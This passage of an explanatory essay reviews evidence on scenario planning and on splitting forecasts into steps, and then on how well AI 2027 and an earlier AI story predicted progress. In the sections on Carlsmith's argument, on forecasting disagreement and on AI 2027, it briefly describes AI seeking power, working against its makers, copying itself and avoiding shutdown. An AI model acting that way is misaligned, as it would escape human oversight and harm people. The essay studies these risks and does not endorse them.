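### Transport experts and thirty-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested the method on people who make long-range decisions for a living. They ran three one-day workshops at US transport agencies that had to choose infrastructure for the next thirty years. The participants included freight company executives, government planners and consulting firm owners. The agencies told them that their views would inform the actual plans.

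A few days before each workshop, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer. The experts read their scenario, discussed what it would mean for the region, and divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be. They answered the original questions again at midday, saw the results from all the scenarios after lunch, and answered the questions once more at the end of the day.

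At the port that hosted the second workshop, experts changed about 70% of their judgements by the end of the day. Average confidence hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certainty, because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. It is too early to tell whether 0.81 was too high, since the results of the investments won't be known for decades.

After working through only one scenario, experts tended to shift their judgements towards it. Among changed judgements, 63% of those about investments that looked useful in the expert's assigned future became more favourable, and 69% of those about investments that looked wasteful there became less favourable. These figures are partly circular, because the experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful. Still, they suggest that experts who work through a single future tend to plan for it, which is a good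 argument for showing every expert several.

Experts were less likely to change the judgements they had been most sure of. In the first workshop, they changed only 36% of these, but nearly 70% of the others.

The clearest benefit came in the third workshop, where 27 experts at a federal agency chose among four ways of investing in 13 types of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside and deciding later, the most flexible. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, and support for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

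There are reasons for caution. The agencies needed everyone's opinion, so the study had no control group that spent the day discussing the investments without scenarios. The questionnaire pointed out which strategies were more flexible, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for. The 351 pairs of recommendations came from only 27 people, but the statistical test treats them as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, the change is what we would expect if the method works, because people who can picture four different futures have more reason to keep their options open.

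*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) supports the same conclusion with a larger experiment, in which 252 graduate management students worked on a decision. Those who used scenario planning were less prone to the *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains instead of losses. They also reported better decisions than students who used traditional planning tools. The framing result is stronger evidence, because people are poor judges of whether a method has helped them.

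### Scenarios next to sales data

*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) showed how poor that judgement can be. The researchers gave 68 business students twenty weeks of made-up sales figures for each of six phones and tablets, and asked them to forecast week 21. The figures were a constant 125 units plus random noise, so the best forecast was always 125 and any pattern the students saw was due to chance.

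The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. The first saw only the sales charts. The second also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, describing events such as good reviews or a dispute with a supplier. The third read stronger versions of both. Forecasts from students without scenarios differed from 125 by an average of 16.9 units, compared with 24.3 for those with mild scenarios and 23.4 for those with strong ones. A commercial forecasting program given the same charts was off by 10.7.

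The scenarios made the forecasts worse by making the latest sales figure seem more meaningful. When last week's sales of one of the steadier products were 20 units above average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 21 units, and students with scenarios raised theirs by about 30. Goodwin and colleagues think the students paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest movement and discounted the other one. After a good week, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain the increase, which was only noise.

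The scenarios didn't make students less overconfident either. The students also gave the probability that sales would fall within 5% of their forecast, and the researchers used these answers to work out how much variation the students expected. In all three groups, the implied standard deviation was about 5 or 6 units, but the real figure was 12.5 for half of the products and 25 for the rest. For a forecast of 125, a standard deviation of 5 would mean a 79% chance of sales falling within 5%. With the real standard deviations, the chances were about 38% and 20%.

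The students then decided how many units of each product to make. On average, the plans of students who had read scenarios would have led to sales of between 3% and 6% fewer units than the other students' plans. When the researchers replaced every student's forecasts with the program's and recalculated the plans, the difference between the groups was no longer significant, so the poor forecasts probably caused it. Yet the students who had read scenarios rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting at about 4.3 out of 5.

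### When Canada's futures added up to 158%

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported on about two decades of forecasts by political experts. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas and were more willing to criticise their own. Foxes were generally the better forecasters. Scenario exercises push people to consider more possibilities, so they ought to have made hedgehogs more like foxes and improved their forecasts.

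Tetlock had experts try scenario exercises on the futures of Canada and the Japanese economy, and the economist Bryan Caplan described the results for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should. After they imagined the ways Canada might break up or hold together, the average total was 158%. The exercise also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Foxes who specialised in the subject did worst, while many hedgehogs dismissed the unfamiliar stories and stayed closer to their original forecasts.

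Support theory predicts totals like this, because spelling out the routes to an outcome tends to make it seem more probable. LeCompte, reviewing *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and that it grew with more detail.

The obvious repair is to divide every answer by the total. Here is an invented expert whose answers add up to 158% after the exercise:

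| Outcome | Before | After | After, divided by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays much as it is | 75% | 76% | 48% |
| Quebec gains much more autonomy | 15% | 42% | 27% |
| Quebec secedes | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The numbers in the last column add up to 100%, but they differ from her original answers. She now gives secession 25% instead of 10%, and the first outcome 48% instead of 75%, although nothing in the exercise made her doubt the first outcome. Rescaling would restore her original answers only if the exercise had inflated all three by the same factor, which is impossible here because 75% times 1.58 is more than 100%.

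Suppose that Canada stays much as it is. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes, so a higher score is worse. Her first forecast scores 0.095. Her rescaled forecast scores 0.404, which is slightly worse than the 0.394 for the contradictory answers it came from. Rescaling makes probabilities consistent, but it doesn't undo the influence of the vivid stories.

If Quebec had seceded, the rescaled forecast would have scored better than the original (0.86 against 1.40). The finding that scenarios made the experts less accurate therefore depends on how a few historical events turned out, and LeCompte describes the evidence as limited. The totals above 100% are firmer evidence of a problem, since they are wrong whatever happens.

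When Tetlock pointed out the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to resolve it by returning to the forecasts they had made before the exercise, while foxes moved towards the proportions that the stories had suggested. Exercises about the past had some benefit. Experts often remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were, and thinking about how things had looked at the time partly corrected those memories.

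Tetlock later worked with a team that randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The scenario training, which took about 45 minutes, taught forecasters to consider more possibilities and draw decision trees, but also to avoid overpredicting change or letting the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%.

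Scenario training made forecasts more accurate, but training in probability helped more. Among people who worked alone, the average Brier score (lower is better) in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with training in probability. The scenario training also included warnings about arithmetic, so the improvement could have come entirely from those warnings. Scenario thinking may still be safe for forecasters who check their arithmetic. The team dropped scenario training in the second year.

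### Why the studies seem to conflict

The studies measured different outcomes, and the same exercise can improve one and harm another. Suppose a forecaster estimates a quantity whose true value is 100. Before reading scenarios, she says 102 and gives a range of 98 to 106. Afterwards she says 115, widens her range to 95 to 135, and feels more confident. Her forecast is worse, but her decision may be better than before if she also chooses a plan that would work anywhere in the wider range.

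| Study | Participants | Compared with | Improved | Harmed or unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | Business students | Their own earlier ranges | Wider ranges | |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology students | No scenario | | Higher confidence, with or without a second scenario |
| Meissner and Wulf | Management students | Traditional planning tools | Less framing bias; better decisions by their own account | |
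| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | Their own earlier answers | More flexible choices | Average confidence unchanged |
| Goodwin and colleagues | Business students | No scenarios | | Less accurate forecasts; worse production plans; overconfidence unchanged |
| Tetlock | Political experts | Their own earlier forecasts | Less hindsight bias | Totals above 100%; lower accuracy |
| Mellers and colleagues | Volunteer forecasters | No training | More accurate forecasts | |

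The procedures also differed. Kuhn and Sniezek's students read a short text, while the transport experts spent a day arguing with colleagues from other industries. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people who write their own scenarios may become less overconfident, or that one group could work on the optimistic case and another on the pessimistic case so that neither gets ignored. The harm in their experiment might therefore come from giving people finished scenarios, which is also how most people encounter scenarios about AI.

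On the whole, the case for using scenarios is stronger for choosing plans than for estimating probabilities. Wright and Goodwin (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, recommend using them mainly to choose plans. They suggest that planners evaluate each option against each scenario and ask how flexible the option is, how well it spreads risk and whether anyone could insure against its failure.

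### The climate scientists' dispute

Climate researchers have argued for more than twenty years over whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, published forty scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, grouped into four families with different stories about population, economic growth and technology. The panel deliberately gave none of them a probability. The following year it used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

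In 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in the journal *Nature* to experts presenting warming scenarios without estimating their odds. A government deciding how much to spend on sea walls needs to know whether 5.8°C of warming is a serious possibility or a remote one. If the experts wouldn't estimate the odds, he argued, people who knew less would.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities from the natural sciences don't apply to emissions, which depend on human choices. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century the way a physicist repeats a measurement. They feared that spurious expert opinion would hide the uncertainty instead of describing it.

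Other researchers soon supplied the missing probabilities. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9°C. But the results of equal weighting depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The panel highlighted six scenarios, three of them from a single family of rapid economic growth. That family has a probability of 50% if the six scenarios are weighted equally, but 25% if the four families are. The writers had chosen the number of scenarios to illustrate different energy technologies, not to indicate probabilities.

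Researchers had the argument again over RCP8.5, a later high-emissions scenario that many of them described as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this label misleading, because the scenario assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They wanted scientists to stop presenting a worst case as the most likely one. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario the same year. They pointed out that cumulative emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of its projections, and thought it was still useful for planning up to the middle of the century.

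Schneider was right that readers would supply their own odds, since many of them treated a scenario without a probability as the expected future. This doesn't answer Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection, because experts' probabilities might have been poor too. But a rough judgement, such as "we think this one is unlikely", would have prevented much of the confusion without false precision.

### How far does this apply to AI?

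The results of the transport workshops apply best to decisions about AI. The participants were experts advising on investments meant to last for decades, without knowing what the future would be like. Governments face much the same problem when they fund AI safety research or plan for job losses. Flexible plans seem at least as valuable for AI, which changes faster than roads do. But the experts were less likely to revise the judgements they were surest of, and the same may be true in AI, where some people hold very firm views about when transformative AI will come.

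The sales experiment applies less well to AI forecasts. Its data had no trend, so following the latest figure was always a mistake. Measures of AI progress often do have trends, so an expert who expects more progress after a strong result may be right. The tendency to favour whichever scenario fits the latest news could still matter. An expert who reads a fast and a slow scenario in the week of an impressive release may discount the slow one, but might have discounted the fast one after a disappointing month.

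Tetlock's experts are the most similar to AI forecasters, because they gave probabilities for disputed events several years away. They may also be the most worrying comparison, since survey organisers like to recruit curious, open-minded people. Organisers can require answers to add up to 100%, as Karger and colleagues did, but an expert can still give a vivid scenario too large a share. Asking for probabilities both before and after the stories would reveal any shift.

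Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should use forecasts of artificial general intelligence to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for an attack or a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to deal with, and Sarma and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They also suggest naming in advance the developments that should trigger a change of plan, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

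The evidence on flexible choices supports this advice, but no experiment has tested it on AI policy. The advice is easiest to follow when preparation is cheap. A government can write a contingency plan for very rapid progress without knowing whether the chance is 5% or 50%. But whether it should retrain a million workers now or wait five years may depend on that probability.

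## Does splitting a forecast into steps make it more accurate?

Splitting a forecast into steps makes some estimates more accurate, but nobody has shown that it does so for forecasts of transformative AI. It is more clearly useful for finding where experts disagree.

Forecasters call this method *decomposition*. An expert estimates the probability of the first step, then of the second assuming the first has happened, and so on. The expert then multiplies the results. The arithmetic is the same as for a detailed story, but the expert has to put a number on each event.

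### Six steps to a catastrophe

The best-known example in AI is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. It split the risk that AI systems take power from humanity into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. Carlsmith considered AI systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

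Open Philanthropy also published reviews of the argument by twelve people, most of whom gave their own probabilities for the same steps. Later the company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the probabilities, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of the superforecasters and two reviewers, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

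| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
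| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| **All six multiplied** | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| **Overall estimate given** | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith's own calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. That increase could have come from small changes to several steps. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps' probabilities gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8%, a nearly sevenfold difference. When he put in the lowest and highest values he found reasonable, he got about 1% and 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

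The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The estimates varied this much even though the reviewers used the same steps, but comparing their answers at each step shows where they disagreed. Thorstad and Kokotajlo gave almost the same probability that people will be able to build the systems by 2070, but they disagreed about whether making them safe would be hard.

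The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, giving them a combined 42% against his 21%, but they gave the last three only 0.5% against his 25%. Their overall estimate hides this difference. Someone who wanted to change their minds would do better to argue about whether people could stop a dangerous system after it had done serious damage than about whether powerful AI is coming. Carlsmith thinks the last step is largely an ethical question, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends this kind of exercise, in which people put their own probabilities into someone else's steps.

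The superforecasters' overall median of 1% is five times the product of their medians for the individual steps, but such a gap can appear even when every forecaster is consistent. For example, one forecaster might give two steps probabilities of 90% and 10%, a second might give them 10% and 90%, and a third might give both 10%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives only 1%.

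### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some of Carlsmith's critics think multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about a 2% chance overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

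The difference between 25% and 74% is more informative than the single result that Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the weak candidate of August 2015 in the late stages, when he should have pictured one strong enough to have won the early stages. Comparing Silver with the markets is a little unfair to him, because the markets also knew *how* Trump had won the early stages.

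People make this mistake when one hidden cause affects several steps. Suppose that governments and companies will turn out to be either careless or careful about AI, with a 50% chance of each. If they are careless, each of three steps towards a disaster has a 90% chance, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and an expert who multiplies these figures gets 12.5%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably a careless one, so the second step now has an 82% chance. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. The right answer is

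0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36%,

nearly three times as high.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, partly because they have read so much about overconfidence. Nate Soares calculated in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ for the whole chain, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

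Soares got 77% overall with a shorter, three-step version (85%, 95% and 95%) and about 69% with all six steps. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% either way, but he warned that by then he was used to thinking in six steps. This is weak evidence of how much the number of steps matters for other experts, because it comes from two people checking their own answers, and Soares called his numbers quick and off the cuff.

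The last part of the objection is that a chain leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his result a lower bound, since somebody might, for instance, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. Kokotajlo's overall estimate, by contrast, was 21 percentage points above the product of his steps. He shared the worry about multiplying many stages, but he may also have been counting catastrophes that don't fit the steps.

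### What a single number can hide

Carlsmith replies that when an argument has few steps, or none, it can be hard to see how many things have to go right for it to be true. Someone who forecasts the conclusion directly may not notice that it depends on six separate events. He also points out that some outcomes do require many things to happen. For example, it is not a fallacy to multiply probabilities when forecasting whether someone will win the lottery, be struck by lightning and be eaten by a shark.

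The programmer Jeff Kaufman had a similar experience with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Two friends had mostly convinced him that it could work. To find out why he still doubted it, he listed everything that could go wrong, estimated each chance, and became far more sceptical. Yudkowsky called his list an especially bad case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his estimates did take the earlier steps into account, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. His request for more examples seems fair, since Yudkowsky offered one failed forecast and one that nobody can check yet.

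Soares recommends also writing a chain for the opposite outcome, because he doesn't think shortening the original chain is enough. To survive until 2070, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and researchers who take safety seriously. A cautious forecaster might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stresses that these aren't his own numbers. The same caution that made catastrophe look unlikely now makes survival look unlikely, so the forecast depends on which outcome the forecaster splits into steps.

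Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival, and got a 95% chance. But he had listed six ways for humanity to escape, any one of which would be enough, so the new version was logically equivalent to the old one and could hardly have given a different answer. If an expert writes a chain of requirements for each outcome and finds that both look unlikely, at least one of her chains is wrong, but she still has to work out which.

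### When does decomposition help?

Psychologists have mostly tested decomposition on quantities they can look up. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported experiments in which 280 people estimated such quantities, either directly or by estimating the parts and multiplying them. Decomposition made the estimates more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise it often made them less accurate.

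Splitting a forecast into steps can make it more or less accurate. Suppose a person estimates three quantities and multiplies them, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Some of the errors cancel, so the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. That is much more accurate than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of ten, but less accurate than one that is wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors all run in the same direction, none of them cancel, and the product is wrong by a factor of eight. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how people judge chains of steps, the errors in forecasts of AI catastrophe do all run in the same direction.

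People are very unsure whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which counts in favour of splitting the forecast into steps. But splitting a forecast works because people know more about the parts than about the whole, and that may not be true here. Carlsmith found it difficult to estimate how much harder it would be to build a safe system than a dangerous one that looks attractive to use. His 40% for that step may be no better informed than a direct guess at the overall probability.

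Top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method "all the time", according to a participant's recollection that a reader relayed in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. But they might have been just as accurate without it. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI experts to forecast the same event either directly or in steps. Such an experiment could also vary the number of steps to test Soares's claim.

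### Questions that would change a forecast

Researchers can also split up a forecast by asking which nearer events would change it most, instead of forming a chain. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then named events that would raise or lower that probability a lot. Some of these events mattered only if others had happened first, so the answers formed a branching tree. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions for eight superforecasters.

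To measure how informative a question is, the researchers need to know how likely the event is and what the forecaster would believe after either answer. For example, a worried expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event at 20%. Her estimate of the risk would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. A question about an event that would change her mind completely but has almost no chance of happening would be a poor one, since she would almost certainly learn nothing from it.

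On this measure, questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of the best was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Even this question gave the superforecasters on average only 3.6% of the information they would get from knowing whether AI causes extinction.

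McCaslin and colleagues measured how much eight people *expected* to change their minds. These people may react differently when the events happen, and a large change of mind can make a forecast less accurate. The team suggests checking from 2030 whether forecasters update as they predicted. That would show how well the forecasters know their own reasoning, but not whether their estimates of extinction risk are accurate.

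### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute used the same kind of question to study why a worried group and a sceptical group disagreed about AI risk. The worried group had eleven experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism movement. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. In April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

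In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the groups' forecasts barely changed. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Outside events contributed to the second change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups either, because each could summarise the other's arguments well.

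One of the best short-run questions was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that, for a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. Most of the disagreement about 2100 therefore doesn't come from different expectations about the next few years, at least for the events the participants thought of.

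A small gap wouldn't have shown that the forecasts were accurate, because both groups could have been wrong. The project was better at showing what the groups disagreed about. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. They disagreed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 and 2045. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, the medians were only ten points apart, at 30% and 40%.

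The worried participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, like Carlsmith's. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help to forecast the future and wanted to see real AI systems behave dangerously first. Agreeing on a better set of steps would probably not have brought the groups much closer.

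## How well have written scenarios predicted AI progress?

The two best-known AI scenarios have predicted the technology well, the business around it less well, and politics worst. Scenario writers describe the future step by step, but they give one outcome at each step instead of estimating its probability, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Most of the published grades also come from the scenario writers themselves or from people who discussed the grading with them.

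### Writing the future one period at a time

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about the arrival of superintelligence. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems get better at coding through 2025 and 2026 and come close to automating it fully in early 2027. China steals the company's leading model. By the end of 2027, AI that improves itself far outperforms the best humans at every mental task. After staff find signs that the AI is working against them, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, and AI kills almost everybody in 2030. In the other the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

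The team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They extrapolated trends, held about 25 war games and collected comments from more than 100 people.

In Filan's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that he and his co-authors wrote what they thought most likely on the big points, such as whether AI turns against its makers. They also filled in many details that they thought unlikely. For example, he recalls giving the AI's exact goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

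They also didn't want to pick the most likely outcome every month. If some extreme event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome never includes one. But over two years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

The format also affected the date. The story matched Kokotajlo's median of 2027 when the team began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the team kept the original dates because moving the events by a year would have taken far more work than changing a probability.

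Lifland says the authors wrote the second ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. They also tried to write an ending in which the world slows down for much longer, but couldn't make the international politics believable. They learned something about their own views from the attempt, though failing to imagine a path is weak evidence that none exists.

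### Earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo had used the same method in August 2021 for *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023, and continued up to 2026. He thought most stories are unrealistic because authors choose the ending first and arrange events to reach it. The hopeful ending of AI 2027 partly departs from this method, since the team set out to write a better outcome.

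The 2021 story came out of a workshop on vignettes, which are short, concrete histories of the future. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes how participants write a draft, ask others whether it is realistic, and revise it until the objections subside. The organisers hoped to find out whether abstract views about AI, including predictions of extinction and proposals for safety, had plausible concrete versions. They had held two small workshops by October 2021.

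### The most likely year and the median year

In November 2025 the authors of AI 2027 added a note to their website. At publication, 2027 had been their *modal* year, the single most likely one, but their medians had been somewhat later. Both statements can be true when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as in this invented example:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
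|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 9% | 66% |
| Later or never | 34% | |

The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 70% chance that AI won't have arrived by the end of 2027.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the date of *automated coding*, the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland gave this a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His probability therefore rises by an average of about 15 percentage points a year until his median date, then by about 1 point a year over the next four decades.

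A scenario has to be set at some date, and AI 2027 has its date in the title. Readers naturally took 2027 as the year its authors expected the events to happen. Lifland told Filan that the name helped draw more attention to the exact year than the team had anticipated.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that the Guardian, the Independent and others wrongly compared the old modal year, 2027, with newer medians or with a model's output. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had moved from 2028 to December 2030, so starting from 2027 would have added a year to an already large delay.

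### Grading the 2021 story

Jonny Spicer graded Kokotajlo's claims about 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Spicer listed everything in the text that could be read as a prediction and scored each item 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if clearly right. Spicer also rated how hard each prediction had been, from 1 to 5. The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Spicer changed several scores after showing them to Lifland.

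| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

More than half of Kokotajlo's claims were right, but the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. None of the wrong claims were easy ones. Spicer's impression was that Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on social ones, and that he underestimated AI's capabilities.

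Kokotajlo reviewed the whole story with the editor Clara Collier. The next table sorts some of the main claims by type, using Spicer's grades and Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

| Type | Claim in the 2021 story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By 2025, companies let models run longer before answering instead of making them bigger | Largely right |
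| Capability | AI assistants become useful in 2026 | Right |
| Capability | Training on games such as Diplomacy produces these assistants | Wrong: companies used coding, maths and web research |
| Business | By 2023, revenue repays training costs within about a year | Right |
| Business | Growth in chatbot use slows in 2024 | Wrong |
| Business | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong |
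| Politics | The US and China fight over chips in 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| Politics | AI propaganda and censorship help split the internet into ideological territories by 2026 | Mostly wrong |

Kokotajlo attributes his successful technical predictions to asking what the obvious next use of existing technology would be. Once a model can write text, for example, it can write notes to itself while working on a problem. He admits that he was partly lucky with the exact years. His political predictions depended instead on what companies and parties would want to do with the technology. He had expected technology firms to keep steering political debate and their opponents to build an internet of their own, but several firms became more neutral or changed sides.

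### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the claims about 2025 in its own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports one clear miss on capability. The team had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, but progress was much slower.

For each quantity the scenario predicted, the team compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. If a score takes nine months to make a gain that takes six months in the scenario, the pace is 6/9, or 67%. The overall figure was roughly 65%, but it depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Weighting all predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, whereas averaging within each category first gives 58% to 66%. The team preferred the second, less flattering method because they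 care more about what AI can do than about how much computing power it uses.

A pace of 65% delays the later events too. In the story, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends at 33 months. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

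*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also goes through the story sentence by sentence, and the authors judged most of the claims without numbers to be on pace. AI agents that book trips and run errands appeared but struggled to find users, as in the story. Coding agents became a large business. AI helped a good deal with coding, but less with the rest of AI research. The authors overestimated the leading company's lead over its rivals, which they had imagined as three to nine months and later put at zero to two. They also noted that their description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true in April 2025, so it counts for little as a prediction.

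The scenario's political predictions are mostly untested. The theft by China and the committee's vote are set in 2027, so the grades for 2025 don't show whether the authors predict politics any better than Kokotajlo did in 2021.

### How the authors' own forecasts moved

The story has stayed the same since April 2025, but its authors have shifted their forecasts by years, both earlier and later. In the table, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

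| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
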